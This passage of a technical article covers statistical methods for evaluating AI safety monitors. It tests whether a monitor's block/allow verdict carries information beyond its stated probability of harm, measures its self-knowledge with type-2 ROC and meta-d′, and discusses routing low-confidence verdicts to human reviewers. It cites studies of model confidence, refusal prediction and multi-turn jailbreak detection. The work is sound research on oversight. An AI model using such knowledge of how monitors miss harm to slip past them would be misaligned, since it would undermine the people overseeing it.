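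Testing on held-out cases matters because adding a predictor, here the verdict, nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. The probability-only model also needs to be flexible. If it assumes a straight line where the true relationship is curved, the verdict may improve predictions only by correcting that error. When a monitor uses few distinct ratings, the tester can easily avoid this problem by treating each rating as its own category.

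The same procedure can also start with the verdict and add the probability. In the example, adding the verdict to the probability reduces the average squared error by 13%, and adding the probability to the verdict reduces it by 4%. Each report contains information the other lacks, so the operator should use both. If only adding the probability had reduced the error, the verdict would be redundant for ranking cases, and if neither addition had, the two reports would be interchangeable.

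For a significance test, Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, recommend testing the new predictor within the regression model, for example with a likelihood-ratio test. They also mention the Mantel-Haenszel test, which suits tied ratings. It compares the number of blocked harmful cases at each rating with the number expected if the verdict were irrelevant. At 0.95 the monitor blocks 180 of 300 cases, so it should block 90 of the 150 harmful ones by chance, but it blocks 120. At 0.70 the expected number is 8.75 and the actual number is 20. Dividing the squared total excess by its variance gives

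(30 + 11.25)² / (18.1 + 5.4) ≈ 72,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Vickers and colleagues warn against using the DeLong test to compare nested models, although it remains valid for comparing two separate reports. In their simulated studies of 500 patients, the DeLong test gave a significant result for a useless new predictor at most 0.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When the predictor was useful enough for the likelihood-ratio test to detect it about 60% of the time, the DeLong test usually detected it only 10% to 30% of the time. A tester who relied on the DeLong test would often wrongly conclude that the verdict adds nothing to the stated probability.

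A report can pass this test even if it is the less accurate of the two. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score used nine items from the patient's record. The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while the best threshold on the score was right for 79%. Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items. Swapping the decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2, so the decisions contained information that the score lacked.

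The comparison with monitors is imperfect, because doctors can talk to and examine the patient. A monitor's verdict and stated probability come from the same model reading the same text. If the verdict adds information, it must be because of how the model produces the two reports. Possible causes include rounding, randomness or a stated probability that doesn't reflect everything behind the decision.

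### Beliefs and decisions in medical cases

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They reason that if the details of a case affect an agent's choice only through its belief about an unknown outcome, the choice can't add information about that outcome once the belief is known. This holds for a wide range of preferences and for agents that choose partly at random. So if a model's actions still predict the outcome after accounting for its stated probability, that probability can't be the whole belief behind its actions.

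Passing the test doesn't show that the stated probability is any good. As Yamin and colleagues point out, an agent that picked its actions and its probabilities at random would also pass.

The study used four clinical settings, each with 200 cases and five repetitions. Two settings came from real data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two came from statistical models that a pediatrician had built for fever and infant crying. The LLMs stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and made a decision in another, so neither answer could influence the other. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, which resembles a monitor's choice among "block", "allow" and "review".

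The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error on held-out cases, in percent:

| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Infant crying | 6.9 | 6.3 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 4.9 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

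Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities imperfectly summarize what the models' decisions reveal, but the gaps are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, although the size of the gap depends as much on the setting as on the model. Even GPT-5 with high reasoning had a gap of 10% on heart disease. The averages are also uncertain, and only the intervals for GPT-5 with high reasoning (1.3% to 8.5%) and Llama (6.1% to 24.3%) exclude zero.

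A separate test based on mutual information rejected conditional independence for all 16 combinations of model and setting, but that result is less convincing. The test compares each reply with its nearest neighbors, which may include other replies about the same patient. Those replies have the same outcome and often the same action, which can look like a link between the action and the outcome. The error comparison in the table avoids this problem by keeping all five repetitions for a patient in the same fold. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the mutual-information test found a dependence even though adding the action didn't reduce the error.

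Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the dependence, and often increased it. This isn't surprising, because Yamin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which can give neighboring ratings the same corrected value. The action may still differ between cases that now have the same probability.

Randomness could explain part of the gaps. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A decision from a separate conversation is therefore a second judgment of the same case, which can help even if it contains no special kind of information.

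A verdict from a new call could split the 300 tied cases simply because the monitor reads them again. Suppose that on each reading it independently concludes "harmful" for 80% of the harmful cases and 40% of the harmless ones. The new verdict would then be "block" for 120 harmful and 60 harmless cases, as in the table. But asking for the probability again would split the tie equally well, because the monitor would give a rating of 0.95 to the same numbers of cases. Yamin and colleagues don't report how much a second stated probability would have reduced the error, so the gaps they found may overstate how much information is specific to the decision.

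### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reduce this problem by collecting many answers about each case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying werewolves in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked, in separate prompts, for one numerical probability, two ratings on five-category scales, and thirteen yes-or-no decisions, including bets and decisions with instructed thresholds.

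They then assumed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. The chance of a "yes" to decision j rises with z:

logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(z) is the log-odds, log[z/(1 − z)]. The stated probability varies randomly around z. After fitting these relationships on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three probability reports and predicted the thirteen decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the reports.

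For highly capable models, the concordance (a generalization of the AUC to answers with more than two levels) between predictions and actual answers was about 0.8 to 0.95. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions, which is evidence against a separate quantity that affects decisions but not probabilities.

The stated probability measured the hidden belief fairly well. In the best models, it alone gave over 90% of the above-chance concordance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined.

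Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's decisions still predicted the real outcome once z was known, since predicting the model's other answers isn't the same as predicting the truth. They divided the remaining covariance between decision and outcome by the outcome's base rate, and the result averaged below 5% for highly capable models. The monitor in the example would score about 21% on the same scale, with its stated probability in place of z. However, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing. Their result therefore shows that little information remains outside the whole set of answers, but the stated probability alone could leave out more.

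A model's stated probabilities can also agree closely with its decisions because they track its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide later whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

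Kumaran also used nested regressions to predict correctness and the later decision from token probability and two kinds of stated confidence. When predicting correctness, token probability accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance, and the stated ratings typically added only about 2%. When predicting the later decision, the more useful stated rating alone added 16% to 64%. If monitors behave like this, the verdict might add little to the stated probability because both reflect the same readiness to act, even when acting would be wrong. Testers should therefore include token probability as a third predictor where it is available.

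### One reply or two

Most operators would ask for the verdict and the probability in one reply, as Yang does with the verdict and confidence in the AgentTrust prompt. A language model writes its reply in order, so the second field can depend on the first.

Evidence for such effects comes from LLM judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had a judge score four qualities of a summary in one reply and varied the position of one quality, coherence. A score agreed less with experts' scores when it came later in the reply, and earlier scores influenced later ones.

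Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier score affects a model's judgment. They told eight models that a text was a revision and gave a random low score as its previous score. On average, seven of the models scored the same text lower than they did without this information. The drop on a five-point scale was 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and less than 0.1 for two others. In a classification task from industry, a wrong earlier label changed 10% of the judgments that were correct without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or warning the model to ignore the earlier score didn't reduce the overall effect.

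When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined token probabilities for selected models and tasks, adding information about an earlier evaluation clearly changed the scores, but the exact value of the earlier score made little difference. So the judges weren't simply copying, at least when giving scores, and may have reacted mainly to being told that the text had failed before. A monitor's own verdict a few words earlier is a different kind of context and could have a weaker or stronger influence.

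Asking for confidence after the answer can also help. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated and more predictive of correctness than confidence stated before, though mostly by a modest amount. The gains were largest on math problems. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the two numbers should differ because a model can only estimate beforehand whether it will solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge a particular answer.

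*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports this with measurements inside a model. Activations just after the answer predicted the stated confidence with an R² of about 0.75, compared with 0.2 for activations just before it. The monitor should therefore give its verdict before stating its confidence in that verdict. This reasoning doesn't apply to the probability of harm, which concerns the case itself and can be estimated before the monitor chooses a verdict.

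Collecting the verdict and probability in one reply biases the conditional-independence test toward finding no extra information in the verdict, while collecting them in separate calls biases it toward finding some. In a single reply, the monitor might always follow "block" with 0.95, or write the number first and apply a fixed threshold to it. Either way, the verdict can be inferred from the number, so the test finds no extra information, although a verdict from a separate call might have contained some. With separate calls, the test can find extra information merely because the monitor has read the case twice.

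Written reasoning makes the second bias larger. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate reasoning texts about the same case and then state a probability several times after each text. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the reasoning texts. Two separate calls to a monitor that reasons therefore differ in their reasoning as well as in the report requested.

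### Testing a safety monitor

Neither Yamin and colleagues nor Smolin and Wilder tested safety monitors. Their models diagnosed patients, played a game and predicted experiments, and only the werewolves in the game tried to deceive them. We don't yet know whether a monitor's verdict adds information beyond its stated probability, but a straightforward experiment could answer the question.

For each labeled case, a tester would make six calls to the same monitor, with the same definition of harm in every prompt:

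- two calls that ask only for the probability of harm;
- two calls that ask only for a verdict;
- one call that asks for the verdict and then the probability;
- one call that asks for the probability and then the verdict.

The main analysis would predict harm from one stated probability, then add either a verdict or the other stated probability. If adding the verdict reduces the error more, the verdict contains information that a second stated probability doesn't. If both reduce it equally, the improvement comes only from making an extra call. The reverse analysis would start with one verdict and add either a probability or the other verdict.

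The replies that contain both a verdict and a probability show what happens in ordinary use. If the probabilities within each verdict vary less when the monitor gives the verdict first than when it gives only a probability, the verdict is probably influencing them. The tester could also present the same verdict as somebody else's, as in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. A higher probability when "block" is presented as the monitor's own verdict would suggest that the monitor is defending its decision.

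Yamin and colleagues assume that an agent's preferences depend only on its action and the outcome, not on other features of the case. A monitor may violate this assumption by taking severity into account, for example by blocking possible database deletions more readily than possible insults. If its ratings of 0.95 are also right more often for deletions than for insults, "block" will predict harm among cases with that rating simply because it identifies the deletions. Including the type of harm in both models removes this effect. A verdict that helps only in this way is still useful to an operator, who could get the same benefit by setting a different threshold for each type of harm.

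The number of cases needed depends mostly on ties, which are cases with the same rating. Suppose a two-valued verdict reduces the squared error by 5% within a group of tied cases. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 160 cases in the group, and detecting a 1% reduction takes nearly 800. Most of these cases should come from the highest ratings, because ties there limit the recall at 1% false alarms. The tester should report that recall for the probability alone, for two probabilities, and for the probability with the verdict. The intervals should be computed by resampling whole cases instead of single replies.

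## Can a monitor tell when its own verdict is wrong?

If a monitor tends to be less confident when its verdict is wrong, an operator can act on the confident verdicts and have people check the others. Type-2 analysis measures this tendency by comparing the monitor's confidence in its right and wrong verdicts, whereas type-1 analysis compares its ratings of harmful and harmless cases.

With two levels of confidence, "sure" and "unsure", there are again four outcomes:

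| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | Type-2 hit | Type-2 miss |
| Wrong verdict | Type-2 false alarm | Type-2 correct rejection |

The type-2 hit rate is the share of correct verdicts in which the monitor is confident, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong verdicts in which it is confident. A correct "allow" therefore counts as a type-2 hit if the monitor is confident in it. When confidence has more than two levels, each boundary between levels gives one pair of rates, and *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) plots these pairs as a type-2 ROC curve. The area under this curve works like the ordinary AUC, with right and wrong verdicts in place of harmful and harmless cases.

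### One area for two verdicts

Take the monitor that judged 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, and count both "warn" and "block" as flags. Suppose it also reports whether it is sure of each verdict:

| Outcome | Cases | Sure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection (harmless, allowed) | 850 | 765 | 90% |
| Miss (harmful, allowed) | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Hit (harmful, flagged) | 170 | 102 | 60% |
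| False alarm (harmless, flagged) | 150 | 66 | 44% |

The monitor gives high-confidence ratings to 867 of its 1,020 correct verdicts (85%) and 90 of its 180 wrong ones (50%), so the type-2 area is (1 + 0.85 − 0.50)/2 = 0.675. But the same calculation gives only 0.55 for the "allow" verdicts alone and 0.58 for the flags alone.

The pooled area is higher because the monitor is sure more often when it allows a case, and because most right verdicts are allows while most wrong ones are flags. In 69% of pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, the right one is a correct rejection and the wrong one is a false alarm. The area for those pairs alone is 0.73. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) show in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* that the pooled type-2 rates are weighted averages of the rates for each verdict. Even if confidence depended only on the verdict, with the monitor sure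 on about 90% of allows and 52% of flags, the pooled area would be about 0.62, although the confidence ratings would give an operator who knows the verdict no further information.

The pooled area also changes with prevalence. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, this monitor would have a pooled area of 0.565. For the agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, it would be 0.73.

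Pooling can also lower the curve. In an example from Maniscalco and Lau, a person with a d′ of 2 is sure of 59% of their right answers and 14% of their wrong ones when they use the same confidence standard for both possible answers. When they use a stricter standard for one answer than for the other, they are sure of 54% of their right answers and still 14% of their wrong ones.

Testers should therefore analyze allows and flags separately. Misses make up only 30 of the example's 180 errors, so the pooled area mostly reflects false alarms. Of those 30 misses, 24 are among the 789 allows that the monitor rated as sure. Harm is more common among the 91 allows rated as unsure, but the rate is still only 6.6%, compared with 3.0% for the sure ones.

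### Why the area rises with d′

An ideal monitor would base its confidence on how far the evidence lies from its threshold. If d′ is zero, its right verdicts are lucky guesses, and its confidence can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. As d′ increases, the evidence behind right verdicts moves farther from the threshold, while the evidence behind wrong ones stays close to it. In 2003, Susan Galvin, John Podd, Vit Drga and John Whitmore showed mathematically that the area under the type-2 ROC curve depends on both d′ and the position of the threshold.

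The ideal area is easy to derive for the equal-variance model with the threshold halfway between the averages. Let p be the share of right verdicts, and draw one harmful and one harmless case at random:

- With probability p², both verdicts are right, and the harmful case has more evidence of harm.
- With probability (1 − p)², both are wrong, and the harmful case has less.
- With probability 2p(1 − p), both cases get the same verdict, so one verdict is right and the other wrong. The harmful case then has more evidence exactly when the right verdict lies farther from the threshold.

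The ordinary AUC is the chance that the harmful case has more evidence, so

AUC = p² + 2p(1 − p) × A₂,

where A₂ is the type-2 area. Solving for A₂ gives these values:

| d′ | Share of right verdicts | AUC | Ideal type-2 area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A monitor with a d′ of 3 could leave much of its evidence out of its confidence ratings and still have a larger area under the type-2 ROC curve than an ideal monitor with a d′ of 1.

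### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure that takes this into account. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal monitor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute d′ and c from the verdicts.
2. Imagine an ideal monitor whose d′ is m and whose threshold has the same relative position, so that its criterion is c × m/d′.
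3. Give it separate confidence boundaries for allows and flags, and work out how often it would be sure. If it is sure of a flag when the evidence exceeds k, it is sure on a share Φ(m/2 − k)/Φ(m/2 − c × m/d′) of its hits. For false alarms, −m/2 replaces m/2.
4. Find the m and the boundaries that make the observed ratings most likely. This m is meta-d′.

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 1 as ideal and a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating.

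Maniscalco and Lau also describe how to fit meta-d′ to each verdict separately. The monitor in the example has a d′ of 2.07 and a c of 0, which gives:

| | Allows | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sure when right | 90% | 60% |
| Sure when wrong | 80% | 44% |
| Sure when wrong, ideal monitor | 59% | 14% |
| Type-2 area | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Type-2 area, ideal monitor | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| M-ratio | 0.47 | 0.33 |

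The type-2 area is smaller for allows, but the M-ratio is higher. A monitor that is sure on 90% of its correct rejections can't have a large area with only two confidence levels, even if it uses all its evidence. The estimate for allows is fragile because it depends on only 30 misses. The monitor was sure on 24 of them. If it had been sure on 23, meta-d′ would be 1.20, and if it had been sure on 25, meta-d′ would be 0.71.

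Fitting one meta-d′ to both verdicts would give a value between 0.69 and 0.97. The monitor's greater confidence in its "allow" verdicts raises the pooled area but would not raise this value, because the method fits separate confidence boundaries for each verdict.

### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to three language models. The models decided whether a text was positive or negative (20,000 texts), whether a sentence came from speech or writing (10,000 sentences), and whether a "the" was missing from a sentence (10,000). They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

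| Task and model | d′ | Type-2 area | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment: Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing: GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Speech or writing: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Speech or writing: Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the": GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
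| Missing "the": DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Missing "the": Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The models' confidence was informative on every task but always below the ideal. The type-2 area largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed between sentiment and speech or writing, so the fall in its type-2 area from 0.87 to 0.73 does not suggest a loss of self-knowledge. The two measures can also rank models differently. DeepSeek on sentiment had a larger area than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 and 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 and 0.77).

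Part of the drop in area comes from coarse ratings. On the missing-"the" task, Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels. An ideal rater with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 and a fine scale would have a type-2 area of about 0.64, compared with the observed 0.55. The M-ratio corrects for the missing levels by assuming normal curves, so Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 depends heavily on that assumption.

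In a second series, Servajean and Servajean tested whether the models act on their uncertainty. The prompt warned that one of the two answers was high-risk, warned that the other was, or didn't mention risk. GPT-5 avoided the risky answer on all three tasks. On the speech-or-writing task, its criterion was −1.21 with a warning about one answer, −0.13 without a warning and 1.00 with a warning about the other. At a constant d′ of 2.31, this range corresponds to false-alarm rates from 52% to 2% and hit rates from 99% to 56%. DeepSeek and Mistral usually shifted in the expected direction too, but by less. DeepSeek's criterion on the sentiment task moved only from 0.14 to 0.31.

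A model could also avoid the risky answer by switching some of its answers at random, but this would reduce d′. Switching half of one kind of answer at random would lower a d′ of 2.31 to about 1.4. In 23 of 27 comparisons, d′ did not clearly change, which suggests that the models mostly switched answers in uncertain cases. The largest exception was GPT-5 on the missing-"the" task, where d′ differed by 41% between one of the warnings and no warning.

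### Questions without two possible answers

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two answers, but much of the research on language models uses open questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer. An earlier version of the paper compared the models' M-ratios, but Cacioli has withdrawn those results.

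Open-ended questions don't have two classes like "harmful" and "harmless", so the earlier version used right and wrong answers instead. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of correctness by confidence, which forced their ratio to be close to 1. The remaining differences between models almost exactly followed the slopes of their z-ROCs. The same problem may affect Dai and Wang's finding that a 0–20 scale gives the highest ratio, because their questions included math problems and general knowledge.

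Cacioli now reports the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

I(correctness; confidence)/H(correctness),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. This measure needs neither two possible answers nor normal curves. On trivia it ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3-8B, with type-2 areas from 0.76 to 0.85. It ranked the models in the same order as the area did.

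Cacioli's second correction, which is just as relevant to safety monitors, was to the program that scored the answers. It had rejected many correct answers because they appeared inside longer sentences. After the fix, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. Wrong labels can make confident right answers count as confident errors. In the monitor example, if 10 of the 24 misses on which the monitor is sure were really harmless cases with wrong labels, correcting those 10 labels out of 1,200 would raise the type-2 area for allows from 0.55 to 0.60.

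In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the questions correctly, but its yes-or-no self-assessment was right only 91% of the time, less often than if it had always said yes. The published rates imply that it said yes for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered about as many questions correctly, the shares were 84% and 53%, so its self-assessments caught far more of its errors.

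Park and colleagues combine the type-2 hit rate and false-alarm rate into a type-2 d′, z(type-2 hit rate) − z(type-2 false-alarm rate), which was 0.68 for Gemini and 0.95 for Claude. Fleming and Lau advise against this measure because it assumes that confidence is normally distributed with the same variance for right and wrong answers, which can't be true if the equal-variance model holds for the original decision. A general tendency toward high confidence can then change the type-2 d′.

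### How far can the measures be trusted?

A monitor that either allows or flags a case meets the two-choice requirement. If a monitor has three ordered verdicts, such as "allow", "warn" and "block", a tester can analyze one boundary at a time, for example "block" against the other two. The monitor must then rate its confidence that the case falls on the side of that boundary it chose. A rating of its confidence in "warn" would be ambiguous, because low confidence could mean that it leans toward either "allow" or "block".

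The assumption of equal variances is harder to satisfy. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data in which the evidence varied more for one class than for the other, and a model with equal variances but different self-knowledge for each answer fitted the data well. The reverse was also true. A low M-ratio for allows may therefore mean only that some harmful cases look very innocent. Suppose the evidence varied 1.5 times as much among harmful cases, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as in the example. Even a monitor that used all its evidence would be sure on 71% of its misses instead of 59%.

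The M-ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is small, because it divides by d′. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave 3,000 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B in two number formats, one of them compressed. Of four subjects, the arts had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed format (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54). The type-2 areas ranked the subjects identically in both formats. All the d′ values were below 0.9, and these were open questions, so the ratios had both problems. At the other extreme, a monitor with a very high d′ makes so few errors that estimating its meta-d′ requires a very large test set, which is why Servajean and Servajean doubled the number of texts for the sentiment task.

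Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people who made two-way perceptual judgments. A good measure of self-knowledge should stay the same if the task gets easier, if people prefer one answer, or if they give higher ratings in general. The results for the two main measures were:

| Influence | Type-2 area | M-ratio |
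|---|---|---|
| Easier task | +2.29 standard deviations | −0.18 |
| Higher ratings in general | +0.51 | +0.27 |

A preference for one answer had no clear effect on any measure, but only ten people took part in that test. Rahnev concludes that the M-ratio is still a good default, since none of the alternatives is clearly better, and recommends tasks with a d′ above 1. Rahnev also warns that a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that evidence gets lost. Inconsistent use of the rating scale can lower the ratio, and mixing easy and hard cases can raise it.

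Safety test sets nearly always mix easy and hard cases. The mix matters for claims about a monitor's self-knowledge, but less for an operator who sees the same mix in practice. That operator can use the type-2 area for each verdict, or just the error rate among unsure cases. The M-ratio is more useful for comparing monitors that differ in d′.

### Models that predict their own refusals

The study closest to a safety decision is *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026). Gondil gave four models 300 requests, each in three wordings, on topics such as weapons, drugs and fraud. The models predicted whether they would refuse and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent each request in a new conversation and recorded whether the model refused. A prediction was correct if it matched the model's own behavior, so the study doesn't measure whether models recognize harm.

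The models predicted their refusals well, with d′ values from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. Their confidence ratings were much less consistent. The last two columns of the table follow from Gondil's published rates, and the area counts a rating of 5 as "sure" and anything lower as "unsure":

| Model | Accuracy | Predictions rated 5 | Accuracy at 5 | Accuracy below 5 | Type-2 area |
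|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85% | 98.3% | 80% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65% | 96.4% | 87% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87% | 89.8% | 83% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79% | 76.3% | 94% | 0.41 |

If people checked the 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions rated below 5, they would find about two-thirds of its errors. For GPT-5.2, 80% of the errors had the highest rating. Checking Llama's lower-rated predictions would be worse than checking predictions at random, since they made up 21% of its predictions but contained only 6% of its errors.

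Gondil attributes Llama's result to poor calibration, but poor calibration alone wouldn't prevent the ratings from separating right predictions from wrong ones. A more likely cause is the pooling of predicted refusals with predicted answers. Most of Llama's errors were predictions that it would refuse requests it then answered. If Llama was generally more confident when predicting a refusal, its errors would have high ratings even if confidence was informative within each kind of prediction. Separate results for the two kinds would show whether pooling is the cause.

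The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, such as when a model declined one part of a request and helped with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 57%, while Llama's stayed at about 80%.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

Suppose the operator in the example has human reviewers check every low-confidence verdict, and the reviewers are always right. They check 243 of the 1,200 cases and correct 90 of the 180 errors, which raises accuracy from 85% to 92.5%. But 84 of those 90 errors are false alarms. The reviewers find only 6 of the 30 misses, so the miss rate falls from 15% to 12%.

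Reviewing unsure allows turns up even fewer misses per case when harm is rare. With 10 harmful actions among 10,000 a day, the monitor would be unsure on about 850 allows a day, and reviewers would find one miss for every 2,800 of these they checked. Checking allows at random would take about twice as many cases per miss. Reviewing unsure flags makes more sense if the aim is to release harmless actions that the monitor would otherwise stop.

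How much it helps to review low-confidence answers depends on the model and the task. In Hu's *Safety-Flag*, stated confidence was usually better than the verdict alone for selecting cases to review. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the trivia answers, accuracy rose by 17 points for Gemma-2 and 26 for the base version of Llama-3. Confidence was much less helpful in *OBJEX(MT)*, a study of jailbreaks by Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025). Three models read conversations in which an attacker spread a harmful request over several messages, then stated the attacker's aim in one sentence. GPT-4.1 was right in 44% of cases, but its average confidence was 88%. As its least confident answers were discarded step by step, its error rate averaged 50%, compared with 56% for all its answers.

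An operator can also ask the monitor directly whether it stands by its verdict. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 models answer forced-choice questions and then choose to keep or withdraw each answer. Five of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers, although nearly all were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, withdrawing wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones, on average over five sets of questions. But its 93-point difference on one of these sets is based on only two errors in 88 questions.

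Confidence-based review also gives the operator a misleading picture of the remaining errors. In the example, reviewers see the 6 low-confidence misses but not the other 24. The operator should therefore have them also check a random sample of the 789 confident allows. A sample of 200 would contain about 6 misses, enough to show that most of the missed harm is among the confident verdicts.

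## When a monitor flags more, has it become better or only stricter?

Suppose an operator rewrites a monitor's prompt and the hit rate rises from 85% to 93%. Whether the monitor has improved depends on what happened to the false alarms:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| New prompt, only stricter | 0.93 | 0.27 | 2.09 | −0.43 |
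| New prompt, better | 0.93 | 0.15 | 2.51 | −0.22 |

In the second row, the monitor flags more harmful and harmless actions but is no better at telling them apart. For the agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, the new prompt would catch about one more harmful action a day and raise about 1,200 more false alarms. In the third row, the monitor catches more harmful actions without raising more false alarms.

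The criterion c also changes in the third row, even though the monitor flags exactly as many harmless cases as before. This happens because c is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages, and the midpoint moves when harmful cases produce more evidence. So a lower c doesn't mean that a monitor has only become stricter, unless d′ stayed the same.

Deciding whether d′ stayed the same takes a lot of data. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that judges damaged buildings from images, classifies a change as a pure criterion shift if d′ changes by at most 0.10 and c changes by more than 0.10. With 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the change in d′ between the first two rows has a standard error of about 0.18 if the two runs are independent, so a true pure shift would fail this test more than half the time. Running both prompts on the same cases reduces the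 error, and a paired bootstrap interval for the change in d′ is more informative than a fixed cutoff.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

Psychophysicists have three usual ways to move a person's criterion without changing the stimuli:

- **Payoffs.** *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* gives the example of a person who watches for a faint light and then has to pay for every one they miss. The person reports the light more often, with more hits and more false alarms.
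- **Base rates.** In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, 80% of the letters were consonants and 20% vowels, or the reverse, which biased people toward the common category.
- **Instructions.** The experimenter asks people to say yes only when they are sure, or whenever they have a suspicion.

*You shall not pass* varied the share of fake IDs in a task close to monitoring, where people checked photo IDs. The share of fakes affected the criterion but had no detectable effect on d′. People often adjust their criterion too little, and *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* discusses possible reasons, such as misjudging the base rate or the consequences of errors.

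A monitor that reads each case in a new conversation can't learn from experience how common harm is. The prompt has to state the base rates and payoffs, so all three methods become instructions. In the experiment with GPT-5, for example, the model avoided whichever answer the prompt called high-risk.

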